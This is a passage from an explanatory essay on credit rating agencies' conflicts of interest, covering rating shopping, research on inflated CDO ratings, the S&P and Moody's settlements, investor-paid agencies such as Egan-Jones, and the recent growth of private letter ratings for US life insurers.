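A downgrade is a change in a rating agency's opinion rather than a loss, however, and the AAA tranches of ordinary mortgage pools mostly paid out. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, tracked American home-loan securities sold without a government guarantee. By the end of 2013, those originally rated AAA had lost 2.3% on average, and those backed by subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) had done particularly well. Very low interest rates helped, because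 many of the borrowers had adjustable-rate loans. But 2.3% is still a high loss for a grade that is supposed to mean almost no risk, and some of the securities lost much more.

The heaviest losses on supposedly safe debt came from CDOs built from mortgage securities. By October 2008, these CDOs had cost Citigroup $34.1 billion, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. Any estimate of the harm from inflated ratings therefore depends mainly on CDOs.

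### The arithmetic of shopping

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose two agencies each estimate how large an AAA tranche a pool can support. Both are right on average, but their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of s. The bank uses the larger estimate.

The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two estimates has no bias, so the bias in the larger one is half the expected gap. The difference between two independent errors, each with standard deviation s, has a standard deviation of s√2, and the expected absolute value of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore about 1.13s, and the bias is 0.56s. With three agencies, the bias rises to 0.85s.

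For a simple pool, s might be one percentage point. On $1 billion of loans, shopping would then add about $6 million to the AAA tranche with two agencies and about $8 million with three. For a complicated pool with an s of five points, it would add $28 million with two agencies and $42 million with three. A new agency would make the problem worse in both cases, even if no agency lowered its standards.

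*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (2009), by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp, models how issuers shop for ratings by obtaining several and publishing only the most favorable. Each extra rating costs money, so an issuer shops only if it expects the agencies to disagree enough to justify the expense. Agencies nearly agree on a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by hiding a rating. They disagree more about complex securities, which makes shopping profitable and published ratings too high on average. Ratings could therefore get worse during a boom in complex products even if the agencies worked as carefully as before.

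Investors could have corrected for the bias if they had known how many agencies a bank had approached and what each had said. But banks did not have to tell them, and many investors took the published rating at face value.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, explains how one agency can serve investors better than two when some investors trust the ratings they see. Suppose an honest agency mistakes one bad security in five for a good one. A single agency then gives 20% of bad securities a good rating. If there are two agencies and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one approves a bad security is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The issuer buys only the favourable rating, and trusting investors buy the security.

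A second agency can help investors who insist on approval from both, because only 4% of bad securities would then pass. A monopoly does better when many investors are trusting and the agency values its reputation enough to stay honest. If it doesn't, a monopoly can inflate ratings too. Bolton and his colleagues expect the temptation to inflate ratings to be greatest in a boom, when more investors are trusting and few securities fail quickly enough to expose a bad rating.

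This simple kind of shopping can't explain most AAA ratings on CDOs, however, because most CDOs had two ratings. Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, with $1.8 trillion of AAA tranches, and found that Moody's and S&P had both rated 84.7% of that AAA debt by value. When a tranche needs AAA from both agencies, the stricter one limits its size, so honest errors would make it 0.56s too small on average. Even a bank that picked the two most generous of three agencies could get only the middle estimate, which has no bias. If AAA tranches were too large, the agencies must have shared a mistake or relaxed their own standards.

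### Did the agencies cater?

In the published version of their study, Griffin and Tang (2012) compared the ratings that one of the three largest agencies gave 916 CDOs with the results of the agency's own model. They did not name the agency. Its records showed how large an AAA tranche the model supported for each deal and how large a tranche the agency had approved.

The agency's model was fairly conventional. A simple simulation built from average figures for each deal gave similar answers, with a correlation of 0.82. The AAA share the agency approved followed the share its model supported much less closely, with a correlation of only 0.49. On average, the approved share was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model supported, and 84% of the adjustments were upward.

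The adjustments also followed a suspicious pattern, bringing very different deals much closer to the same large AAA share. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the model supported an average AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency added 26.8 percentage points to reach 69.4%. For the fifth that did best, the AAA share was 85.3% with essentially no adjustment.

Griffin and Tang found that experienced managers, insurance against losses and lines of credit for emergencies did not explain the adjustments. These features can be good reasons to depart from the model, which did not count them. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, whereas the adjusted ratings should have held up if analysts had been adding useful information.

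Griffin and Tang found a second problem, in the agency's standard for default. Before April 2007, more than 90% of the AAA tranches met only the agency's standard for AA, one broad grade lower. This raised the share of debt rated AAA by only another 2.7 percentage points on average. Once they allowed for both problems, the typical AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

All this shows leniency, but an agency can be lenient without a rival. To test for the effect of competition, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang collected the assumptions that Moody's and S&P each made about the same 716 CDOs. The two agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults would move together by 57%. In a common model, those differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one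 gave it AAA, the other agreed for 96.3% of the debt by value.

The agencies reached agreement partly by departing from their models. When Moody's model supported ten points more AAA than S&P's, S&P raised its result by about seven points. When S&P's assumptions about the underlying assets supported ten points more AAA, Moody's raised its result by about 3.5 points. Both agencies had published methods for judging a CDO's assets, and neither gave a reason to consider a competitor's view.

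The adjustments again predicted later downgrades. When S&P had been more pessimistic than Moody's about a CDO's assets, S&P later downgraded the CDO further than Moody's did. The agencies seem to have returned to their original opinions once the fees for new ratings were no longer at stake. This counts against a possible innocent explanation, that each agency had information its model left out and the same information made the other agency more optimistic.

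Griffin and his colleagues also compared CDOs rated by one of the two agencies with those rated by both. If agencies keep their standards and banks shop for ratings, a deal with only one rating probably failed to get the second, so it should perform worse. Investors seem to have believed this. They demanded about 0.04 percentage points more interest on single-rated deals, so a second rating was worth about $1.5 million to the bank on an average deal, roughly three times the usual fee.

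But the single-rated deals did better. Depending on the statistical method, their odds of an event of default, a formal breach of the CDO's terms, were between about an eighth and two fifths of the odds for deals with two ratings. This fits catering better than shopping, since investors learn nothing from a second AAA rating if the second agency simply matches the first. However, only 11% of the deals had a single rating, and those may have been unusual in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

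Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz had found the opposite in 2009: securities with one rating were more likely to be downgraded. They studied the securities inside CDOs rather than the CDOs themselves, and their data ended in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. The two results could both be right if banks shopped for ratings on the simpler securities and got the agencies to cater to them on CDOs.

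Large issuers seem to have received more favorable ratings. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan's *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012) compared mortgage securities sold by large and small issuers during the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Investors demanded higher yields on large issuers' securities than on similarly rated ones from small issuers, and the prices of large issuers' securities later fell further. A bank that sells many securities brings an agency more future fees, so the agency has more to lose by refusing it a high rating. Large issuers might also have bought worse loans in ways that neither the agencies nor the data captured, but the higher yields suggest that some investors already distrusted the ratings.

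The remedy depends on whether banks shopped for ratings or agencies catered to banks. If agencies rated honestly and banks hid the unfavourable ratings, requiring banks to disclose every rating they sought would largely solve the problem. Disclosure would do much less if agencies had matched each other's favourable ratings, because there would be no unfavourable ones to disclose. That case calls for changing who picks the agency, as in a US proposal for a public board to assign raters.

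### How much the payment conflict explains

The commission's chairman, Angelides (2010), opened a hearing on Moody's by asking whether to blame flawed models, payment by the banks or the push for profits and market share. These causes overlap. For example, an agency that delays introducing a better model to keep its clients is using a flawed model because of a conflict of interest.

The agencies' main defence was that almost nobody had expected house prices to fall so far. Sharma told Congress that almost no homeowners, banks, regulators or investors had expected it. McDaniel told the Senate subcommittee that Moody's was "certainly not satisfied" with how its ratings had performed.

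That defence is partly convincing, because people who lost their own money made the same mistake. Golden West, a Californian lender, kept its riskiest home loans instead of selling them, so it had no reason to deceive anyone about their quality. It simulated how the loans would perform if house prices fell, and its former co-owner Herbert Sandler said that these simulations had proved right for 25 years. After the bank Wachovia bought Golden West and the market turned, losses on those loans jumped, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine*. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, which built CDOs for sale, likewise kept tens of billions of dollars of exposure to them, so someone at those banks had presumably believed the ratings.

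There is also evidence for honest error. In *A Little Knowledge Is A Dangerous Thing*, Luo, Tang and Wang (2009) used simulations to show that the wrong kind of model and a short record of past defaults could account for part of the mispricing of CDOs.

Honest error probably explains much of why the agencies' models were wrong, but it is a poor explanation for why the agencies overrode those models, nearly always in the bank's favour. An honest mistake about house prices would not depend on what a competitor had assumed about the same deal. It also would not lead an agency to make the largest upward adjustments to the deals that its own model rated lowest.

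Regulation increased the demand for AAA debt. Some rules restricted investors to highly rated securities, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations listed these rules among the pressures for inflated ratings. Foreign investors with large savings also wanted investments that were almost as safe as US government debt but paid slightly more. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace found that the cushions against losses in commercial mortgage securities shrank until 2007, and attributed this to investors looking for ways around capital rules.

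That demand helps to explain why banks made so many AAA securities, but it would not have led agencies to approve weak ones if the agencies had gained nothing from doing so. Demand made favourable ratings more profitable, which worsened the conflict of interest in how agencies were paid.

Many investors did too little checking of their own. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would not have attracted his attention. Investors did demand higher yields from large issuers and on CDOs rated by only one agency. But the yields on new CDOs did not reflect the agencies' adjustments or their disagreements. Griffin and his colleagues had to reconstruct these from detailed reports on each deal, most published after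 the sale.

No study has measured how much of the losses came from the payment conflict, but Griffin and Tang's averages allow a rough calculation. About 75% of the average CDO was rated AAA, while the agency's model supported about 63%. The cushion protecting AAA investors was therefore about 25% of the deal instead of the model's 37%. The table shows what those investors would lose with each cushion.

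| Loss on the whole CDO | AAA investors' loss with a 25% cushion | With a 37% cushion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 0% |
| 50% | 33% | 21% |
| 70% | 60% | 52% |

If the agency had followed its model, AAA investors would have lost nothing in the moderate-loss case, but they would still have lost about half their money in the worst case. So for the CDOs that failed most badly, the larger problem was that the model underestimated how many mortgage securities could fail at once. The total loss is the same in each row, but a larger cushion would have moved some of it to investors who had accepted more risk in return for more interest.

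The 2009 draft of Griffin and Tang's study estimated that if the tranches labelled AAA had carried the BBB ratings they deserved, they would have been worth about 20% less when the banks sold them, or $86 billion less across 916 CDOs. This figure measures overpricing at the time of sale rather than later losses, and some of it may reflect poor judgment rather than a wish to please clients.

The payment conflict probably caused a substantial minority of AAA investors' losses on CDOs and a smaller share of their losses on ordinary mortgage securities. Its indirect effect may have been greater. If the agencies had been stricter, banks would have earned less from each pool and might have paid for fewer bad loans, though nobody knows how many fewer.

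### The settlements

The US Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013, accusing it of defrauding investors by falsely claiming that its ratings were independent and objective. S&P replied that the government was punishing it for downgrading US government debt in 2011. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion, half to the federal government and half to 19 states and the District of Columbia. It separately paid $125 million to CalPERS, the Californian pension fund, to settle a case over ratings of other complex securities.

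In a signed statement of facts, S&P acknowledged that business concerns had affected its decisions about its rating models, and that it had continued to issue and maintain high ratings despite growing awareness of problems with the securities. It also withdrew its claim that the lawsuit was retaliation. S&P did not admit to breaking any law, and the settlement contained no finding that it had.

In January 2017, Moody's settled with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia for nearly $864 million. It acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some mortgage securities and had not told the public generally about the difference, but it too denied liability. It also agreed to keep its commercial staff separate from its analysts and to have its chief executive certify compliance with the agreement.

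Moody's settlement payment was close to its revenue from rating complex securities in 2006 alone, about $900 million. It came more than ten years after many of the ratings, probably too late to be much of a deterrent. Neither settlement changed who chose the agencies or who paid them.

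## Rating agencies paid by investors

Until about 1970, investors paid for credit ratings by buying manuals of grades from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and borrowers paid nothing. Moody's then began charging borrowers, but S&P went on selling its corporate ratings to investors until 1974. For a few years, the two largest agencies therefore graded the same bonds while borrowers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P. Decades later, investors' subscriptions funded a small agency called Egan-Jones, which rated many of the same companies as S&P.

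S&P's ratings rose when borrowers started paying for them, though researchers dispute what this means. The ratings also seem to have followed companies' real risk more closely once Egan-Jones began rating the same companies, but this improvement may be exaggerated. Agencies paid by investors have also stayed small, for reasons that go back to the rating manuals agencies once sold to investors.

### Why the agencies began charging borrowers

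An investor who bought a rating manual could copy it for several others. In a 2002 article in the magazine *Regulation*, Lawrence White wrote that cheap photocopying was probably the main reason agencies began charging borrowers instead of investors. In *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, he was less sure, listing four possible reasons and saying that nobody had settled the matter. Copying is a good reason for an agency to want a different payer, but it doesn't explain why borrowers agreed to pay, or why S&P waited four years longer than Moody's to make the change.

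The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 shocked lenders and may have made borrowers more willing to pay for ratings. White pointed out that frightened investors should have been more willing to pay too. A division of Moody's had still rated Penn Central's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on SEC archives.

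The 1936 rule against banks buying speculative bonds gave borrowers a more lasting reason to pay for ratings. White suggested that the agencies were slow to see how much this was worth to borrowers, but a delay of more than 30 years would be very long. New rules fit S&P's timing better. In November 1973 the SEC proposed requiring all brokers to use ratings to calculate how much capital they needed, and S&P began charging companies about eight months later. However, Moody's had switched before the proposal, and there is no direct evidence that the proposal influenced S&P.

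The agencies also needed more money. At congressional hearings in 1967 and 1968, city officials complained that the agencies had too few staff and computers, and the agencies denied that analysts spent only 90 minutes on a rating. By 1995 S&P had 800 analysts and Moody's had 560, up from a handful each.

These explanations are compatible. Copying and a growing workload meant that subscriptions no longer brought in enough money, while regulation and perhaps Penn Central's bankruptcy made borrowers willing to pay for ratings. Chance may have contributed too. White compared ratings to newspapers, some of which get their money from readers and others from advertisers.

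### The same bonds before and after 1974

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's charged borrowers throughout those years, and S&P began doing so in July 1974. If companies had become safer that year, both agencies' grades should have risen, so a change in the gap between their grades on the same bond points to something particular to S&P.

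S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before the switch, but the gap disappeared afterwards. S&P's grades rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimated that the increase cut the borrower's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year in 1974 money, which implies a typical bond of about $50 million.

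The rise occurred only in bonds that were likely to bring S&P larger fees and in bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too. S&P was also not habitually stricter than Moody's. A 1974 report cited in *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* described S&P's municipal bond grades as somewhat higher than Moody's.

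White argued that issuer-pays did little harm for its first 30 years. The agencies had thousands of clients, so no single client could pressure them, and outsiders could easily spot a bad rating on an ordinary bond. The 1974 result suggests that issuer payment affected ratings almost immediately, though the effect was far smaller than the distortions later found in CDOs.

But a higher grade can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies charging borrowers became better and quicker at predicting default, relative to agencies still charging investors. Suppose S&P's analysts knew little about a middling company and graded it BB to be safe. Once the company paid a fee, the analysts could spend a week on its finances, discover that it could comfortably cover its debts, and raise its grade to BBB.

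This account could also explain which bonds gained, because extra research is most useful on weaker companies and larger fees pay for more of it. Both accounts may be partly right, since an agency can get better at ranking borrowers while becoming too generous to all of them. Charging borrowers very probably raised S&P's grades, but it is much less clear that the change made those grades worse.

### Egan-Jones and S&P

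Egan-Jones survived for years before it gained NRSRO status in 2007. Until then, no regulator counted its ratings, so subscribers had little reason to pay for them unless they found them informative. Its early criticism of Enron was good advertising, but one case is weak evidence of an agency's usual accuracy.

The evidence is better on how Egan-Jones affected its rival, S&P. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. The sample contained 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from July 1999 to the end of 2011, according to a digest of the study by the CFA Institute (2014), an association of investment professionals.

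Xia needed a measure of risk independent of both agencies, so he estimated each company's chance of default with a standard model that compares the value of its assets with its debts. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 million and debts of $70 million, and the value of its assets varies over a year with a standard deviation of $15 million. The assets would have to fall by more than two standard deviations to be worth less than the debts. On a normal distribution, the chance of that is about 2%. If the assets start at only $85 million, a fall of more than one standard deviation is enough, and the chance is about 16%. An alert agency should lower the company's rating as its assets fall from $100 million to $85 million.

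S&P's ratings were only weakly related to this measure before Egan-Jones arrived. Afterwards, S&P's ratings were three times as responsive to changes in risk. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades in the three days around each announcement, which suggests that the downgrades contained more news. Its upgrades produced no significant reaction.

S&P seems to have changed only where Egan-Jones gave the lower rating. Fear of embarrassment explains this better than the use of Egan-Jones as a free source of research, because an agency looks worse for missing bad news than for missing good news. If S&P had been using Egan-Jones for research, it should have learned from the higher ratings too.

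The direction of the effect is more convincing than the tripling. Egan-Jones probably chose companies that its subscribers were already worried about, and S&P may have been about to look at them harder anyway. When Egan-Jones gave a lower rating than S&P, it may sometimes have spotted a decline that S&P would have noticed on its own a few months later. The period also included the Enron hearings and the reforms that followed, which put all the large agencies under pressure. Xia could partly allow for that pressure because Egan-Jones began covering different companies at different times, and he ran three further tests of whether Egan-Jones was the cause.

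Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, seems to have made S&P stricter. Fitch's growth may have made the large agencies more lenient, although the evidence for this is disputed. A borrower unhappy with S&P could switch to Fitch, but it had little use for an Egan-Jones rating that no regulator recognized, so S&P did not need to be generous to keep clients away from Egan-Jones. Egan-Jones therefore made a false S&P rating more likely to be discovered without taking much of the extra profit S&P earned from its reputation.

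Companies may also have behaved differently. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that after Egan-Jones began covering their company, managers volunteered more bad news and reversed accounting choices that had made profits look better. It found no such association for coverage by S&P. The effect on disclosure was stronger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their ratings.

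However, Egan-Jones did not remove S&P's conflict of interest. Han Xia and Günter Strobl found that S&P was especially likely to rate a company above Egan-Jones' rating if the company had a lot of short-term debt, a new chief executive or finance chief, or a history of giving S&P only a small share of its bonds to rate. Such companies might soon need more ratings, or might be persuaded to buy them from S&P. They found no sign that bond yields reflected any of this, so investors may not have noticed. Egan-Jones, which has an interest in publicizing such results, displays the abstract on its *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* page.

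### Are investor-paid ratings better?

Investor-paid agencies used to change their ratings before issuer-paid agencies did. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, tested whether rating changes by one kind of agency predicted changes by the other. They found that the investor-paid agencies' lead weakened after the American reforms of 2002 to 2006, and that each kind's changes then helped to predict the other's. S&P and other issuer-paid agencies had apparently become quicker, whether because of the reforms, the competition or both.

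*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones's corporate bond ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate, so neither payment model reliably produced stricter or more accurate ratings. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, however, and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, which gives investors more warning.

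This is evidence against the idea that changing who pays is enough to make a rating good. It does not contradict Xia, because if Egan-Jones pushed S&P to improve, a later comparison should find little or no advantage for Egan-Jones. Investors might have benefited from Egan-Jones's existence even if they would have done better to read S&P's ratings.

A second case is China, where agencies mostly charge borrowers. In 2010 China Bond Rating opened there, run partly as a public utility and partly on investors' money. The nine traditional agencies became more likely to downgrade, and less likely to upgrade, companies that China Bond Rating also covered, and their ratings of those companies became more informative. This happened whether or not the company had asked China Bond Rating for a rating. The gap between China Bond Rating's grade and the others' also helped explain bond yields, so investors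 evidently took its ratings into account.

The agreement between the two countries makes Xia's result more believable. But the improvement in China was limited. Fifteen years later, Caixin Global's *China’s Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) still described inflated ratings and defaults by companies with top grades. Chinese agencies had begun to try charging investors, giving everyone a short summary for free and selling the full analysis.

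### The trouble with subscribers

The Chinese trial allows for the fact that a letter grade is almost impossible to keep secret. A long report is harder to pass on in conversation, but a subscriber can forward it more easily than anyone could photocopy a manual. Suppose an agency spends $1 million a year and has 100 subscribers who pay $10,000 each. If 20 of them cancel and read a friend's copy, the remaining 80 must pay $12,500 each, which gives more of them a reason to cancel.

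Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, modeled competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. The investor-paid agencies produced more accurate ratings but never took over the market. Investors have to pay for a rating before they know whether the bond is worth buying, and they lose that money if it isn't. Other investors can benefit from the research without paying for it, and borrowers and their agencies adjust to the competition. In the model, investor-paid ratings made society worse off because two sets of analysts did the same work. That conclusion depends on how much the second set of analysts improves the first set's ratings. If Egan-Jones made S&P's ratings more reliable for everyone, including non-subscribers, the duplication may have been worthwhile.

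Selling ratings also means that some investors know more than others. A fund that learns of a downgrade first can sell its bonds to one that hasn't heard. In Bongaerts's model, investors without the better ratings end up with more of the bonds that subscribers have rejected. Similarly, according to the SEC's 1972 report, the Moody's division that rated Penn Central's debt told Goldman Sachs about the railroad's problems but did not tell the public. Goldman, which was already selling the debt, then sold it faster.

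Coverage is also limited. An agency that depends on subscribers will cover companies whose bonds many subscribers own, and may not rate a small borrower with a dozen lenders. When issuers pay for ratings, that borrower can buy one.

Subscribers can also want particular ratings. A fund that holds a bond loses money if a downgrade lowers its price, while a fund betting against the bond gains. These preferences may roughly cancel out among a mixed group of subscribers, but not when regulation makes most of them want the same thing. For example, insurers can hold less capital against higher-rated bonds, so they would ideally buy a bond that pays as much interest as a risky one but is rated as safe.

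Fazeli (2020), in the unpublished draft *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as such clients would want. Egan-Jones might also have sincerely thought that the market was undervaluing those bonds. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, note that earlier research found investor-paid ratings to be more conservative, but argue that capital rules can make investors seek inflated ones. Most of Xia's data predate the end of 2007, when Egan-Jones became an NRSRO. Before then, an inflated rating from it could not have reduced anyone's capital requirement.

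## Private ratings bought for life insurers since 2018

American life insurers have a strong reason to want high ratings on the bonds they own, and many now get those ratings privately. A private letter rating goes to the party that pays for it and a few others, including the insurer's regulator, but not to the market. Life insurers held $46 billion of bonds with such ratings in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025.

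Three studies from 2026 found that privately rated bonds were riskier than publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Their estimates of the extra risk differ, and two of the studies reach different conclusions about which bonds account for it. The two agencies that have commented say they hold private ratings to the same standards as public ones.

### How a grade becomes a capital requirement

A life insurer collects premiums that it may not pay out as claims for decades. It invests the money, mostly in bonds. State regulators make it hold capital, meaning assets beyond what it expects to owe, so that it can still pay policyholders if some of the bonds default. The states follow common standards set by their coordinating body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

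To work out the capital it needs for each bond, an insurer multiplies the bond's book value by a percentage that depends on its grade. Until 2021 there were six percentages, and an AAA bond needed as much capital as an A-minus one. Bo Becker and Victoria Ivashina found in 2015 that insurers took advantage of this by choosing the riskier, higher-yielding bonds within each group. In 2021 the NAIC replaced the six groups with 20, so that each notch has its own percentage. Most of the percentages below come from *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) and from Drexler and Polacek. The current BBB figure comes from The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds*.

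| Grade of a $100 million bond | Capital under the old rules | Capital since the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $0.39 million | $0.16 million |
| A-minus | $0.39 million | $1.02 million |
| BBB | $1.26 million | about $1.5 million |
| BB-plus | $4.46 million | $3.15 million |
| BB-minus | $4.46 million | $6.02 million |

Suppose an insurer lends $100 million to a manufacturer. One agency would grade the loan BB-plus, so the insurer would need $3.15 million of capital. Another agency grades it BBB in a private letter, and the insurer needs only $1.5 million. The manufacturer pays the same interest either way, but the insurer has freed $1.65 million, which it can pay to its owners or use to support new policies. On $10 billion of similar loans it would free $165 million. (A discount for diversification makes the real saving somewhat smaller.)

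A life insurer's own analysts can judge a loan to be BB-plus even though the agency rated it BBB, and the insurer can charge interest to match their lower grade. If it needs the agency's rating only for the capital rules, a generous grade is more useful to it than one that confirms its analysts' view. Policyholders would prefer an accurate grade, but they don't choose the agency and never see the rating.

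### Who uses private letters, and who writes them

The insurer or the agency sends the letter to the NAIC's Securities Valuation Office, which translates the grade into a capital charge. Drexler and Polacek of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago write that the office has had to accept whatever grade an NRSRO gives. Since 2022 insurers have also had to submit a report explaining the agency's reasoning. Since 2024 a bond without that report counts as roughly CCC, which means a capital charge of 23.8%.

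Users of private letter ratings say they want to keep sensitive information confidential. That is reasonable, but confidentiality also stops outsiders from comparing a bond's rating with its price or later performance.

Private ratings covered 1.5% of life insurers' bonds in 2018 and 12.2% in 2025. According to S&P Global (2026), life insurers bought nearly $30 billion of privately rated bonds in one recent quarter, 9.7% of the bonds they acquired, and about 95% of the privately rated bonds were investment grade. Insurers owned by private equity firms rely on private ratings most. The Financial Times' *Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?* reports that private ratings cover 36% of the rated portfolio at Everlake, which Blackstone owns, and 24% at Athene, which Apollo owns. But the share is also 24% at Massachusetts Mutual, a traditional insurer.

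Moody's, S&P and Fitch dominate public ratings but have little of the market for life insurers' private letter ratings. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), Morningstar DBRS and Egan-Jones together supply about 86% of these ratings, measured by the value of the bonds. KBRA and DBRS also competed for commercial mortgage ratings after 2008.

It isn't always clear who pays for private letter ratings. Drexler and Polacek treat them as investor-paid, and Egan-Jones says most of its business comes from investors. KBRA discloses, in a report by three of its executives (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt, 2026), that issuers, insurers, guarantors and underwriters pay it for ratings. Who pays may matter less here than in the public bond market, because a borrower that pays for a private letter needs a grade that suits the insurer it hopes to borrow from.

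### A warning that the commissioners withdrew

NAIC analysts warned in 2024 that generous private ratings could leave insurers with too little capital, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). They had examined 109 securities that the Securities Valuation Office had graded and that later received private ratings. The private ratings were three notches higher on average.

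That sample was small and probably unrepresentative, because an insurer had a reason to look for a better grade only if it was unhappy with the office's. The industry objected to the report, and in May 2025 the NAIC withdrew it for "further editorial work". By June 2026 it had not published a new version.

KBRA accused Fitch of misleading the market by using the withdrawn study to question KBRA's ratings, according to a May 2025 *Financial Times* article reproduced on the website of ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. Fitch had a commercial reason to criticize agencies that were winning this business, but supporters of competition hope rivals will criticize each other's work. Fitch had no better evidence than that study of 109 securities because it could not see most of its rivals' private rating letters.

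### Comparing bonds with the same grade

Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School ran a much larger test in *Rating Without Market Discipline* (2026), a working paper. According to the investment writer Larry Swedroe in *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*, the data cover 650 life insurers from 2018 to 2025, with more than 2.8 million yearly bond observations. Insurers must report whether each bond's grade came from a public rating, a private letter or the NAIC's own office, so the researchers could compare bonds with the same grade from different sources. They counted how often insurers had to write down bonds for losses they no longer considered temporary.

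Privately rated bonds were about twice as likely to need a write-down within a year as publicly rated bonds with the same grade. Both write-down rates were below 1%, but the years studied were fairly good for borrowers. The researchers inferred from the gap that private grades were 2.5 to 3.3 notches too high, which would make a private BBB about as risky as a public BB-plus or BB.

The gap was wider among bonds from the same issuer, mostly in those below investment grade, where privately rated bonds were 4 to 7 percentage points more likely to be written down. Agencies were also slower to downgrade privately rated bonds. In an average year, 3.5% of bonds were downgraded, and the rate was 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points lower for privately rated bonds than for publicly rated bonds of the same grade.

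Insurers seem to know that they can get better grades from private ratings. When a bond moved from the NAIC's own grading to a private letter rating, its grade rose more than four times as often as it fell. Rises and falls were about equally common for bonds that moved from the NAIC's grading to a public rating.

The researchers blame secrecy, because investors can't punish an agency for ratings they never see. Private ratings were as accurate as public ones for the few bonds that had a private rating at one insurer and a public rating at another. Agencies may have taken more care when someone could compare their private ratings with public ones. However, these bonds made up at most 3.4% of privately rated bonds in any year, and companies with public ratings may simply be easier to judge.

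The researchers estimated the missing capital by lowering every private rating by two notches. Insurers would then have needed about $4.5 billion more capital on average from 2021 to 2025. The study also gives a five-year total of $22.6 billion, but the smaller figure is more useful because the total appears to count much of the same missing capital again each year.

### KBRA's reply

KBRA sells private ratings and so has an interest in defending them, but some of the objections by Cox and colleagues are sound. A write-down is an accounting decision, and a bond can default without one or recover after one. The study also inferred the two-notch error from write-downs rather than observing it directly. It then applied that error to every private letter rating, although its strongest results came from bonds below investment grade, which are only about 10% of the total.

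The study's data also didn't identify which agency had rated each bond, so the study can't show that KBRA, or any other particular agency, was lenient. A strict agency might share the blame for a lax one's ratings. Morningstar made the same complaint to Bloomberg, in the article that The Royal Gazette reprinted, while Egan-Jones declined to comment.

Other objections are weaker. Cox and colleagues correctly point out that the main test treats a one-dollar write-down like a multimillion-dollar one, but according to Swedroe's summary, the study also measured the size of write-downs. The average was roughly 19%, and those on privately rated bonds were 6 to 11 percentage points larger. The study also noted that analysts at the smaller agencies were less experienced. KBRA replied that the older agencies had plenty of experienced analysts before the 2008 crisis, which is a fair point about experience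 but doesn't show that KBRA's ratings are accurate.

KBRA also argues that the missing capital, about $4 billion by its estimate, is trivial because it equals roughly 0.5% of the industry's capital. But that percentage is based on all the capital insurers hold, including the large amount above the regulatory minimum. KBRA calculates that the ratio of capital to the regulatory requirement would fall from 868% to 830%, which implies that the requirement would rise by about 4.6%.

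The industry could easily afford that, but the effect would be uneven. An insurer with private letter ratings on 36% of its bonds would face about three times the average increase if those ratings were equally inflated.

### Why insurers bought the letters

Drexler and Polacek used the NAIC's reform of capital charges to test why insurers buy private letter ratings. The NAIC disclosed the new charges in 2017, about four years before they took effect. If insurers bought these ratings only for confidentiality, those facing larger increases in their charges should have bought no more of them than other insurers.

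If insurers had kept the bonds they held at the end of 2017, the average charge would have risen more for some than for others. Among large insurers, those facing bigger increases had already turned to private letters more by 2018. By 2021, an extra percentage point on the average charge was associated with a private-letter share 11 percentage points higher.

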